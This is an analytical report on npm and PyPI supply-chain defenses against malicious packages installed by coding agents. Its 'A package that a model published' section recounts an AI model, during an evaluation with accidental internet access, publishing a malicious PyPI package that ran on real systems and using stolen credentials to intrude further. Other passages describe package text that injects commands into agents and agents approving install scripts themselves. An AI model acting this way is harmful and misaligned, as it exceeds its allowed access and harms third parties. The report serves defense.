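npm identified the approved source repository by its name. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm did not check the number. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, somebody else could sometimes claim the old name and publish the package from there. Such a release would even carry valid provenance, although the record would name the attacker's repository.

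Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 others exposed to it. Together they had over a million downloads a month, an average of roughly 700 per package. GitHub permanently retires the names of some popular repositories, but Bloom says its count includes only names that an outsider could claim. Nobody knows whether an attacker ever used the flaw.

Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub stopped replying after July 8 and ignored six more messages. GitHub announced a fix on October 2, almost four months after the report. GitHub told Zorz that it had worked to validate the report and ship fixes, but didn't address the delay.

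Trusted publishing settings that nobody has yet used successfully now expire after 48 hours. The first successful release ties the settings to the repository's permanent identity, so a new owner of the old name can no longer publish. GitHub didn't specify in its statement whether it also did this for settings that maintainers had used before October, so it is unclear whether the fix covers all 1,500 packages.

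Bloom argues that coding agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install so many packages. It estimates that agents install about 70 a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting indirect dependencies. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that the estimate is based partly on "two to three" direct installs a day on developers' machines, which would be only 60 to 90 a month. The total of 350 makes sense if this rate is per agent, since a developer's machine can run five or more.

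Adebayo also reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. Bloom sells protection against such installations. The incident shows that agents do try to install these packages, but nothing indicates that this one contained malware.

### A person approves each release

After the first Shai-Hulud worm, Weaver argued that registries should require human consent for every release. npm now offers this as staged publishing. A build can still run unattended, but it uploads the finished package to a queue, where nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor.

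GitHub's overview dates staged publishing to May 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported the launch that month. The web address of GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* contains the year 2025, which must be wrong because the text refers back to a feature from February 2026, announced in *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026).

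Staged publishing addresses several of the attacks above. An attacker with a stolen token or a hijacked workflow could upload a release to the queue, but couldn't make it available without the maintainer's second factor. This would probably have stopped the unauthorized Nx and Cline releases, because those maintainers weren't expecting a release and would have had no reason to approve one.

Requiring a maintainer to approve each release would help less when the maintainer is expecting a release and an attacker has tampered with the build. The maintainer would see the right package and version number in the queue at the right time. To find the malicious code, they would have to open the finished package and compare it with the source, and few people are likely to do that for every release. A maintainer who wants to attack users or their agents can also just approve the malicious release.

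Staged publishing is also optional, and GitHub's announcements include no figures on how many packages use it. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a package can have several trusted publishing configurations, and a release needs to match only one. If one allows direct publishing, a release that matches it can skip the staging queue, even if the others require staging. GitHub recommends limiting all of them to staging.

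PyPI doesn't have an equivalent queue yet. It is waiting for a standard that includes "staged previews", and for now it recommends that projects on GitHub require a person to review each run of the publishing workflow.

### Names and new accounts

The controls described so far protect existing packages. Two-factor login and trusted publishing don't protect users from a malicious new package, because the attacker who created it is its rightful publisher and passes both checks.

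Since 2025, PyPI has automatically flagged possible typosquatting when someone creates a project. PyPI reports no detection rate for these checks. They should work best on misspellings, and would have caught few of the package names that language models invented and Spracklen and colleagues collected.

From June 26 into July 2025, somebody used more than 250 new accounts to create 1,525 empty projects with invented names on PyPI. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) explains that the administrators learned of the campaign on July 8, twelve days after it began, when a user reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended a project that did not exist. PyPI removed all the projects and blocked new registrations from the accounts' email service.

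PyPI mentions slopsquatting in connection with the report, but this doesn't show that the publisher chose names from models' answers. PyPI suspects that the names may have come from the commands of popular projects, which often differ from the projects' own names. A model could also easily confuse the two.

Neither PyPI nor npm seems to reserve the names that models invent. PyPI often blocks reuse of a removed project's name, but only after an attack. It could easily reserve the 41 names on Churilov's list that its rules leave open, but it could not reserve every name that any model might invent. Reserving a short list of names that several models invent looks like the best compromise, although the benefit might be small because so few of Churilov's names attracted registrations.

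### A package that a model published

In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 accidentally tested PyPI's defenses during an Anthropic cybersecurity exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to have no internet access but did because of a configuration mistake.

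The fictional company's setup instructions listed a nonexistent PyPI package for new developers to install. Claude created a PyPI account and published a malicious package under that name. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it.

One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs PyPI packages to check them for malware. The most serious known harm came through this scanner. The code obtained credentials from it, and Claude used them to get into more of the company's systems.

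Anthropic's later, fuller assessment revised some of the first account. Claude had registered with a disposable email address from a provider that PyPI had not blocked, then published three versions of the package. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about what the model believed. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

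The incident is weak evidence of how often coding agents install invented packages. The name came from a document inside the exercise, so nobody outside had an obvious reason to want the package. Presumably some of the 15 systems, and perhaps most, were automated scanners.

An hour is a fast response by 2025 standards, but it was too slow for the security company. PyPI's account checks also failed to stop an automated publisher. PyPI has since tightened its email address checks and now rejects addresses it identifies as disposable. Its summary of the change doesn't mention the Anthropic incident.

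### Scanning before release

On July 28, 2026, npm announced pre-release malware scanning, which can catch malicious packages before anyone installs them. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), a scan typically takes about five minutes, or 15 or more at busy times. npm then releases the package, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. In the staged publishing queue, a maintainer can approve a release only after the scan has finished.

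GitHub was already scanning every version, but previously the package could be available while the scan and review took place. In April 2026, it explained that a person confirmed each detection, because even a false-alarm rate of 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. If a share $b$ of releases is malicious and the scanner flags a share $s$ of malicious releases and a share $f$ of legitimate ones, then the probability that a flagged release is malicious is

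$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}$$

GitHub's figures for npm suggest that about 1% of releases are malicious. If a scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate releases, 48% of the releases it flags will be malicious. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate releases, that share rises to 90%. A scanner that blocks releases automatically therefore needs an extremely low false-alarm rate.

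OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but criticizes GitHub for publishing neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. The criticism is fair, since there is no way to measure how well the new scan performs without them. The article also argues that five minutes is too short to run a package and observe its behavior thoroughly, so the scanner will mostly catch familiar malware. That seems likely for the automatic decision, although npm can hold a suspicious package for longer.

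Some of the article's other criticisms go too far. GitHub can promise a decision in about five minutes and still have people review every detection, which the article disputes, because five minutes is the typical delay for all releases. The great majority need no review, and GitHub allows longer delays when a person has to look. GitHub also said that hundreds of new packages contain malicious code. That is not a count of the packages its existing scanner missed, so it doesn't support the subtitle's claim that the scanner lets hundreds of malicious packages stay published each day.

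The scan also has limits that a better scanner would share. In PromptMink, the outer packages contained no malware. A dependency confusion attack depends on a company's private registry, which npm can't access. A package can also be harmless when first published and turn malicious in a later version, though npm will scan that version too.

To reduce false alarms, npm now asks publishers of legitimate security tools to declare that their code can resemble malware and to include a file explaining its purpose. OpenSourceMalware objects that no attacker would make such a declaration. That is probably true, but the declaration could still help reviewers clear legitimate packages faster.

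### Reports, quarantine and the LiteLLM attack

Registries also depend on people to report malware that gets through. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) introduced a button for this on each project's page. Until later that year, PyPI's administrators could do little about a reported project except delete it, which was very hard to undo. They therefore had good reason to check carefully first, and the project stayed available while they did.

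PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a faster option, which hides a project from package managers and stops its owner from changing it. An administrator can reverse the quarantine if the report was wrong. Between August and December 2024, administrators quarantined about 140 projects. They removed all but one, which they cleared after its owner took out code that broke PyPI's rule against obfuscation. This suggests that the reports that led to quarantine were nearly always right, so PyPI planned to quarantine a project automatically once enough trusted people reported it.

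In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. These times presumably start when the report arrives, so they exclude the time the malware was available before anyone reported it. The workload has also grown, with PyPI receiving 700 to 800 new projects a day in 2026, about twice the 2025 average.

The attack on LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models from many companies, shows what these response times mean for a popular package. In March 2026, attackers exploited Trivy, a security tool that the project used in its builds, and obtained a PyPI token. They used it to publish releases that stole credentials from the machines that installed them. They attacked Telnyx, a library for communication services, in the same way. PyPI's *Incident Report*, from April, gives these times:

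| Stage | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1h 19m | 1h 45m |
| First report to quarantine | 1h 12m | 1h 57m |
| Total exposure | 2h 32m | 3h 42m |

Reports from trusted researchers automatically triggered the quarantine of Telnyx, but it still took longer than the quarantine of LiteLLM. Automatic quarantine has to wait for enough reports, and LiteLLM, a very popular package, drew 13 from users. Two cases are too few to show whether automatic quarantine is usually faster.

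LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute. Over the 152 minutes of exposure, that would be about 258,000 installs. PyPI counted just over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, so their share was roughly

$$\frac{119{,}000}{152 \times 1{,}700} \approx 46\%$$

PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installs were unpinned, meaning that the installer fetched the latest version instead of a fixed one. The share would be 53% with 15 million installs a week and 39% with 20 million, which PyPI rounds to that range.

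This is a reasonable estimate, but it assumes the attack happened at an average time of the week. If LiteLLM had 2,500 installs a minute during those hours, the share would be only 31%. Some of the 119,000 downloads presumably came from researchers and scanners examining the malware.

Quarantining the package as soon as it was reported would have prevented only some of the downloads. If they were evenly spread over time, about 62,000 happened before the first report. This is a good argument for scanning packages before release, and for cooldowns, which PyPI recommends in the same report.

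The estimate is also relevant to agents, because those in the study by Sharma and colleagues tended to accept the latest release from PyPI and npm. An agent that did so during the LiteLLM attack would have installed malware. An agent that noticed something wrong could also help shorten an attack, but its warning normally goes to the user and reaches PyPI only if someone passes it on.

### Closing old releases

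Pinning a version protects a user from malicious new releases. But a Python release can consist of many files, for different operating systems and versions of the language, and until July 2026 PyPI let projects add files to a release long after publishing it. An attacker who took over a project could therefore have added malware to an old version that people trusted.

PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes the rule that closed this gap. PyPI knew of no attack that had exploited the gap, so the rule has no track record of stopping attacks. Users whose lock files include hashes (fingerprints of each approved file) were already protected, because their package manager would refuse an unfamiliar file. The rule mainly protects people and agents who specify only a version number.

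The 14-day limit on adding files to a release seems to disrupt few projects. Only 56 of the 15,000 most popular projects had added support for Python 3.14 by uploading files to a release more than 14 days old. According to a count in the discussion thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, 1,295 projects had added a file of any kind this late since the start of 2025. A one-day limit would have affected 2,478. Maintainers who miss the deadline can publish a new version instead.

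### Text addressed to agents

Neither GitHub's announcement of publish-time scanning nor PyPI's recent posts mention text addressed to coding agents, and no registry seems to have a rule specifically for it. General rules against malicious content might cover a command to delete a user's work, but in the jqwik case on Maven Central, a user rather than the registry found the command.

Scanners that look for malicious programs are poorly suited to detecting harmful text, and the fake Paperclip skills remained available for three weeks. A text scanner would face the same problems seen with jqwik and PromptMink, because honest maintainers also write instructions for agents, and a README that only exaggerates a package's merits contains no instructions to detect.

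A simpler rule could forbid package text that software reads but people can't see. It would extend PyPI's ban on obfuscated code, which applies regardless of what the code is for. The rule would cover TrapDoor's hidden instructions, if the registry could find them inside the package, and perhaps jqwik's vanishing line. It wouldn't cover harmful steps in plain view, which also fooled agents in Kao and colleagues' experiment.

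At least one outside tool, the open-source scanner *pkg-inject* (2026), is meant to find prompt injections in the metadata and documentation of npm and PyPI packages. It appeared in June as version 0.1.0. Its announcement gives no test results, so its catch rate and false-alarm rate are unknown. Even if it works as described, it would have missed the jqwik command, because that text was in the program's output and the package was on another registry.

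### Which route each defense can block

Registry defenses can block the three routes to harm as follows. A "hijacked release" is a malicious release of a legitimate package, published by someone other than the maintainer.

| Defense | Agent chooses a bad package | Agent obeys package text | Package code runs | Main limit so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | No | In hijacked releases | In hijacked releases | Doesn't stop stolen tokens |
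| Trusted publishing | No | In hijacked releases | In hijacked releases | Accepts releases from a hijacked build |
| Provenance | No | Only if someone checks it | Only if someone checks it | Valid on malicious releases in 2026 |
| Staged publishing (npm) | No | In hijacked releases | In hijacked releases | Optional, and maintainers may approve without looking |
| Name checks (PyPI) | Some misspellings | No | Only by blocking the package | Many invented names remain open |
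| Scanning before release (npm) | If the package contains malware | No announced check | Malware it recognizes | No published catch rate |
| Reports and quarantine (PyPI) | After someone reports it | After someone reports it | After someone reports it | About 119,000 LiteLLM downloads came first |
| 14-day rule (PyPI) | No | In files added to old releases | In files added to old releases | No known attack to judge it by |

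## Checks at the moment of installation

The malicious LiteLLM releases got past PyPI's checks, and other malware will get past npm's. After that, only the package manager and the harness on the user's machine can block a package before its code runs. Most of what they can do doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything odd, which is a big advantage because agents are inconsistent at this.

### Install scripts off by default

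npm 12 came out in early July 2026 and changed three defaults. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm no longer runs dependencies' install scripts, fetches dependencies from Git repositories or downloads them from other web addresses unless the user allows it. The first rule also covers an automatic compilation step, which some releases of the Miasma worm had used in place of an install script.

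pnpm, another package manager that installs from the npm registry, had already stopped running these scripts in January 2025, according to a blog post by Robert. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, writes that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation. If so, the new default would have interrupted most of these attacks, at least for users who hadn't already approved the hijacked package's scripts.

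Blocking install scripts does not stop malicious code that waits until a program uses the package. For this reason, OpenSourceMalware's *The Pros and Cons of NPM v12's Security Improvements* (2026) welcomes the changes but calls them "in part, theatre", and predicts that attackers will adapt. PromptMink already worked this way. Pezo found its malware inside functions that other programs were meant to call, so blocking install scripts would have made no difference.

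The delay helps more when more time passes between installing a package and first running it. If a developer installs a package today and first runs it tomorrow, the registry has a day to remove it. An agent that has to install the dependencies and then import the main module may run the code within seconds. The new default still protects against packages that are installed but never loaded, and a dependency tree of eighty packages may contain quite a few of those.

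### Who approves the scripts

Some packages don't work without their scripts. npm 12 skips any script that nobody has approved, prints a warning and finishes the installation. Gooding explains that a package with parts to compile then fails when a program tries to load the missing part. The user can approve the script with a command, and npm records the decision in the project's manifest, which GitHub (2026) recommends sharing with the rest of the team.

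This procedure doesn't require a person. An agent can run the approval command itself, and Kochan's *pnpm 11.0* announces a way to approve scripts without an interactive prompt. An agent told to get the tests working will see an error about a missing compiled file, and the natural fix is to approve the script. It isn't clear how often agents do this, but blocking scripts by default is a much weaker protection than it appears if an agent can approve them to finish its job.

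The harness could ask the user first, but the user would have little information to base a decision on. npm's list of pending approvals shows the command each script runs but not what the script does. OpenSourceMalware predicts that developers will soon approve scripts automatically, because popular packages such as sharp and puppeteer need them to run. That fits Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts.

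OpenSourceMalware also points to VS Code, which in January 2026 stopped running projects' automatic tasks by default. Attackers kept using them, and many developers switched the feature back on. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers can include a malicious task file with almost no effort, so we can't infer from its continued use how many machines it still reaches.

It would be safer if the agent couldn't approve scripts itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges. Letting a stranger's script run isn't quite the same thing, but the same reasoning applies. A team could require a person to review every change to the approval list. This wouldn't help a user who clones a stranger's project, since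 the manifest already contains its authors' approvals.

### Lock files

With a lock file, later installations get the same package versions as the first. According to PyPI, a secure lock file must also contain hashes of the package files, so a plain list of versions, such as the output of pip's "freeze" command, isn't enough.

A project with a lock file from before the LiteLLM attack would have kept installing the old, clean release. But a lock file protects only versions that have already been chosen. When an agent adds or updates a dependency, the package manager writes a new entry, and the lock file provides no check on whether the new version is safe.

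Pinned versions also become outdated. Bagmar and Saraf searched GitHub for projects that pin popular packages to versions with known vulnerabilities. The results add up to roughly 155,000 repositories for 20 Python packages and 519,000 for 20 npm packages. These totals include copies of projects and may count a repository several times if it pins several such packages. They still suggest that many projects pin a version once and then don't update it.

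### How long to wait

A cooldown is a rule that refuses package versions published less than a set time ago. If the cooldown is $c$, the package manager accepts a version only when

$$t_{\text{install}} - t_{\text{publish}} \geq c$$

Some package managers can enforce a cooldown, installing only versions that have been public for a minimum time. If the registry removes a malicious version within that time, it never reaches users who follow the cooldown. pnpm introduced its setting in September 2025 because registries usually remove malicious versions within an hour. Yarn and Bun, two other JavaScript package managers, soon followed. npm added a cooldown in February 2026 but leaves it off by default, while pnpm has applied a 24-hour cooldown by default since April 2026. The Python package manager uv also supports a cooldown, and PyPI uses three days as its example.

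The attacks described earlier show how much the length matters:

| Malicious release | Time available | 24 hours enough? | 3 days enough? | 7 days enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 2h 32m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nx | 4 to 5 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| torchtriton | About 5 days | No | No | Yes |
| PromptMink inner package | At least 12 days | No | No | No |
| event-stream's malicious dependency | About 2.5 months | No | No | No |

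A 24-hour cooldown would have lasted more than nine times as long as the LiteLLM attack, but it would have done very little against PromptMink. npm removed one of that campaign's inner packages on October 7, 2025, twelve days after ReversingLabs first detected it. It isn't clear when npm learned of the package, so npm may have responded in less than twelve days.

The replacement lasted much longer. ReversingLabs began detecting it that same month, and new versions were still appearing five months later, on March 24, 2026. Developers would not tolerate a cooldown that long.

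LiteLLM had many users, and some of them quickly reported the problem. An obscure package can sit on a registry for months without anyone complaining, so cooldowns should work best against hijacked releases of popular packages and much less well against obscure packages that an agent finds for itself.

pnpm's default is also softer than it sounds. Kochan writes that pnpm won't select versions less than a day old, but the same release leaves strict enforcement off. pnpm can then go ahead with a newer version if it finds nothing older that fits. A brand-new package has no older version, so the default may not stop an agent from installing an invented name that somebody registered an hour ago.

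### If everyone waits

InfoQ (2026) reports that developers debated whether a waiting period would help detection. If users are the ones who discover malware, waiting might just postpone the discovery.

LiteLLM allows a rough check. The first report came 79 minutes after the upload, and quarantine followed 72 minutes later. Suppose that all the reports came from people who had installed the release, and that a share $w$ of users now wait. If the time to the first report grows in proportion as fewer people install, the total exposure in minutes would be about

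$$T(w) = \frac{79}{1-w} + 72$$

If 90% of users wait, this gives a little over 14 hours, which is within a 24-hour cooldown. If 95% wait, it gives about 27 hours, and the cooldown would fail.

This is a pessimistic estimate, because automated scanners and security researchers don't wait for the cooldown to end before examining a release. PyPI recommends cooldowns to give researchers and administrators time to respond. If scanners recognize the malware, it should matter little that most users delay installing it. The worry is more serious for quiet attacks like event-stream, which was discovered because a user noticed something strange. Cooldowns would probably delay the discovery of such attacks, but discovery already takes so long that another day or week hardly changes the outcome.

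### Urgent fixes

A cooldown also delays good releases, including fixes for serious vulnerabilities. CodeNote's *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* describes a team that needed an urgent fix that pnpm wouldn't install for 24 hours. The team considered turning the cooldown off, but worried that they would forget to turn it back on and that other new releases would be installed too, so they exempted only the package they needed.

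Package managers now make it easier to exempt security fixes from cooldowns. When pnpm's audit command repairs a known vulnerability, it exempts the fixed version automatically. npm has added exemptions too, along with a warning when the cooldown blocks a security fix. According to PyPI, Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose dependency updates, ignore cooldowns for security updates by default.

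These exemptions mostly solve the problem, but only for a team that also scans for known vulnerabilities. Agents are a poor substitute for scanning, since those in Bagmar and Saraf's tests seldom mentioned vulnerable versions. An agent, like a person, can also override a cooldown for a single installation. PyPI recommends setting the cooldown once for the whole machine, so that it applies to every ordinary install without anyone having to remember it. This suits agents well, provided they can't edit the setting.

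### Telling the agent to be careful

Bagmar and Saraf tested whether security instructions in the prompt would help. They used a project whose dependency file quietly pointed to an untrusted registry, and another that specified a vulnerable version. Three Codex models tried each project five times at each of four levels of instruction, which makes 15 runs per level:

| Instruction | Hidden source caught | Vulnerable version caught |
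|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Flag any registry other than PyPI | 93% | 0% |

The improvement on hidden sources is large, but the baseline was probably low by chance. In the main study, the same three models caught the hidden source in 9 of 30 runs with no security instruction. The 93% is 14 of 15 runs, which is consistent with a true rate from about 70% to 99%. The most specific instruction also nearly describes the attack, so the test with it measures the models' ability to follow a rule more than their ability to recognize danger.

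The zeros in the last column show that telling a model to check sources did nothing to make it check versions. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an instruction about versions instead, its refusals of one vulnerable package rose from 2 of 10 runs to all 10. Whoever writes the prompt has to anticipate each kind of problem, and a complete list would be very long.

In all ten runs, Sonnet installed a malicious package from an untrusted local registry, then identified it when the user asked for a quick security review. Such a review comes too late to prevent a theft, but a harness could request one automatically after every setup.

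### A fixed check before the install

Bagmar and Saraf argue that the harness should check packages itself. They wrote a program of about 400 lines for Claude Code that intercepts Python install commands before they run. It looks for:

- names very close to those of popular packages
- names that don't exist on PyPI
- packages less than 30 days old
- untrusted registries
- registries or vulnerable versions listed inside dependency files
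- settings that redirect the package manager
- versions with known vulnerabilities that a newer release has fixed

If the check finds any of these, it blocks the command and gives the agent the reasons. This doesn't depend on the model being suspicious or even competent.

The program caught 10 of 11 scenarios. It missed the one in which an error message recommended a package, because the package exists on PyPI and nothing about it looks wrong. Every agent had caught that scenario without help, because the recommendation came from an unusual source. The program caught the vulnerable versions, which no agent had refused in the main study, so the two kinds of check complement each other.

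Bagmar and Saraf tested the program on the cases they had built it to catch, so its result of 10 out of 11 is less impressive than it sounds. They acknowledge this and describe the result as a feasibility demonstration. The eleven scenarios also leave out the project with 377 misspelled names. The program reads the install command, so it can miss packages that the command doesn't name, as with some uv commands. A production version would need to check every package about to be installed, including indirect dependencies.

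The false-alarm figure needs similar care. The name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular PyPI packages, all because their names differ by one character from another popular name. If each package an agent installs had the same 0.5% chance of a false alarm, a command that named 30 packages would trigger at least one about 14% of the time:

$$1 - 0.995^{30} \approx 0.14$$

The test also left out the age and vulnerability checks. All 1,000 packages came from PyPI, so the test could hardly have revealed false alarms about other registries. By default, the program trusts only PyPI and its test site, so it would presumably block the thousands of projects that use PyTorch's own registry. Users would have to add such registries to the trusted list and could make a mistake each time.

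### Approved packages only

An organization can go further and let agents install only approved packages. The guidance from the six agencies, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, recommends a trusted registry of third-party components and an allow list of tools and versions that staff regularly verify. The guidance mostly concerns the tools agents use, not the packages they install, but it warns about tools and agents that load new packages as they run.

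An approved list of packages would block invented names, misspellings and most dependency confusion attacks, however confident the agent was. The list has to include versions as well as names. LiteLLM would have been on many companies' lists, and a list of names alone would have let its malicious releases through.

Maintaining the list takes work. The average npm project in Arafat's sample had more than eighty packages, counting indirect dependencies. Each has its own updates, and reviewers under pressure may approve versions as casually as developers approve install scripts. Reviewing only direct dependencies would be less work, but it would have let PromptMink's inner packages through.

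Some companies instead buy a "package firewall", which checks each package against a list of known malware and blocks any that match. This takes far less work, and it is roughly how Forever Security stopped the agent on its customer's machine. It can't stop malware that nobody has found yet, so it benefits from a cooldown much as a registry does.

### Limiting what the code can reach

All of these checks will sometimes fail, and then the damage depends on what the package's code can reach. The agencies recommend isolating agents and giving them only the permissions their task requires. They even advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with how developers use coding agents now.

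Package installation is hard to isolate because it normally needs network access. On a developer's machine, OpenAI's Codex normally asks before letting a command use the network, though any install script that an approved command runs presumably gets access too. In the cloud, Codex installs dependencies first, then removes the user's secrets and normally disconnects from the network before the agent starts.

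Together, the cloud arrangement and npm 12 can keep a package's code from running until the secrets and the network connection are gone, which neither could do alone. Code that runs during setup can read the secrets and send them out, so the protection depends on npm blocking the install scripts and on nothing in the setup phase loading the package.

A malicious package can do lasting harm even if the agent installs it in a good sandbox, because the agent's finished work may include it. The developer might later run the project from an ordinary terminal, where the package can reach every credential on the machine. Isolation gives more time to find the package, but someone still has to check for it.

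### When the harm lies in text

Few of these checks help against a package whose text misleads the agent. Blocking install scripts has no effect on a README or a line in a test log. A lock file keeps out new text until the next update, so it would have kept the jqwik command out of some projects. A cooldown helps only if somebody spots the text and acts before the cooldown ends. The complaint about jqwik came two days after the release, when a 24-hour cooldown would already have expired.

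The fixed check and the approved list can stop text, including plain advertising, from persuading an agent to install something. The agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommend a standard description format that avoids persuasive language. A company can require that format for its own tools but not for packages on npm. Restricting an agent to approved packages gives it less opportunity to be swayed by a README. Neither check stops text that instructs an agent to upload a file or delete a folder.

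Limits on access help more, because they apply whatever the agent's reasons are. In the experiment by Kao and colleagues, one agent tried to send private data and its sandbox blocked the connection. An agent that obeyed TrapDoor's planted files would have had little to send if the machine held no credentials. But a coding agent needs permission to write in the project's own folder, and the jqwik command was to delete tests and code there. The agencies also recommend making agents' actions reversible. A recent copy of the project would have helped more against that command than any of the checks on the package.
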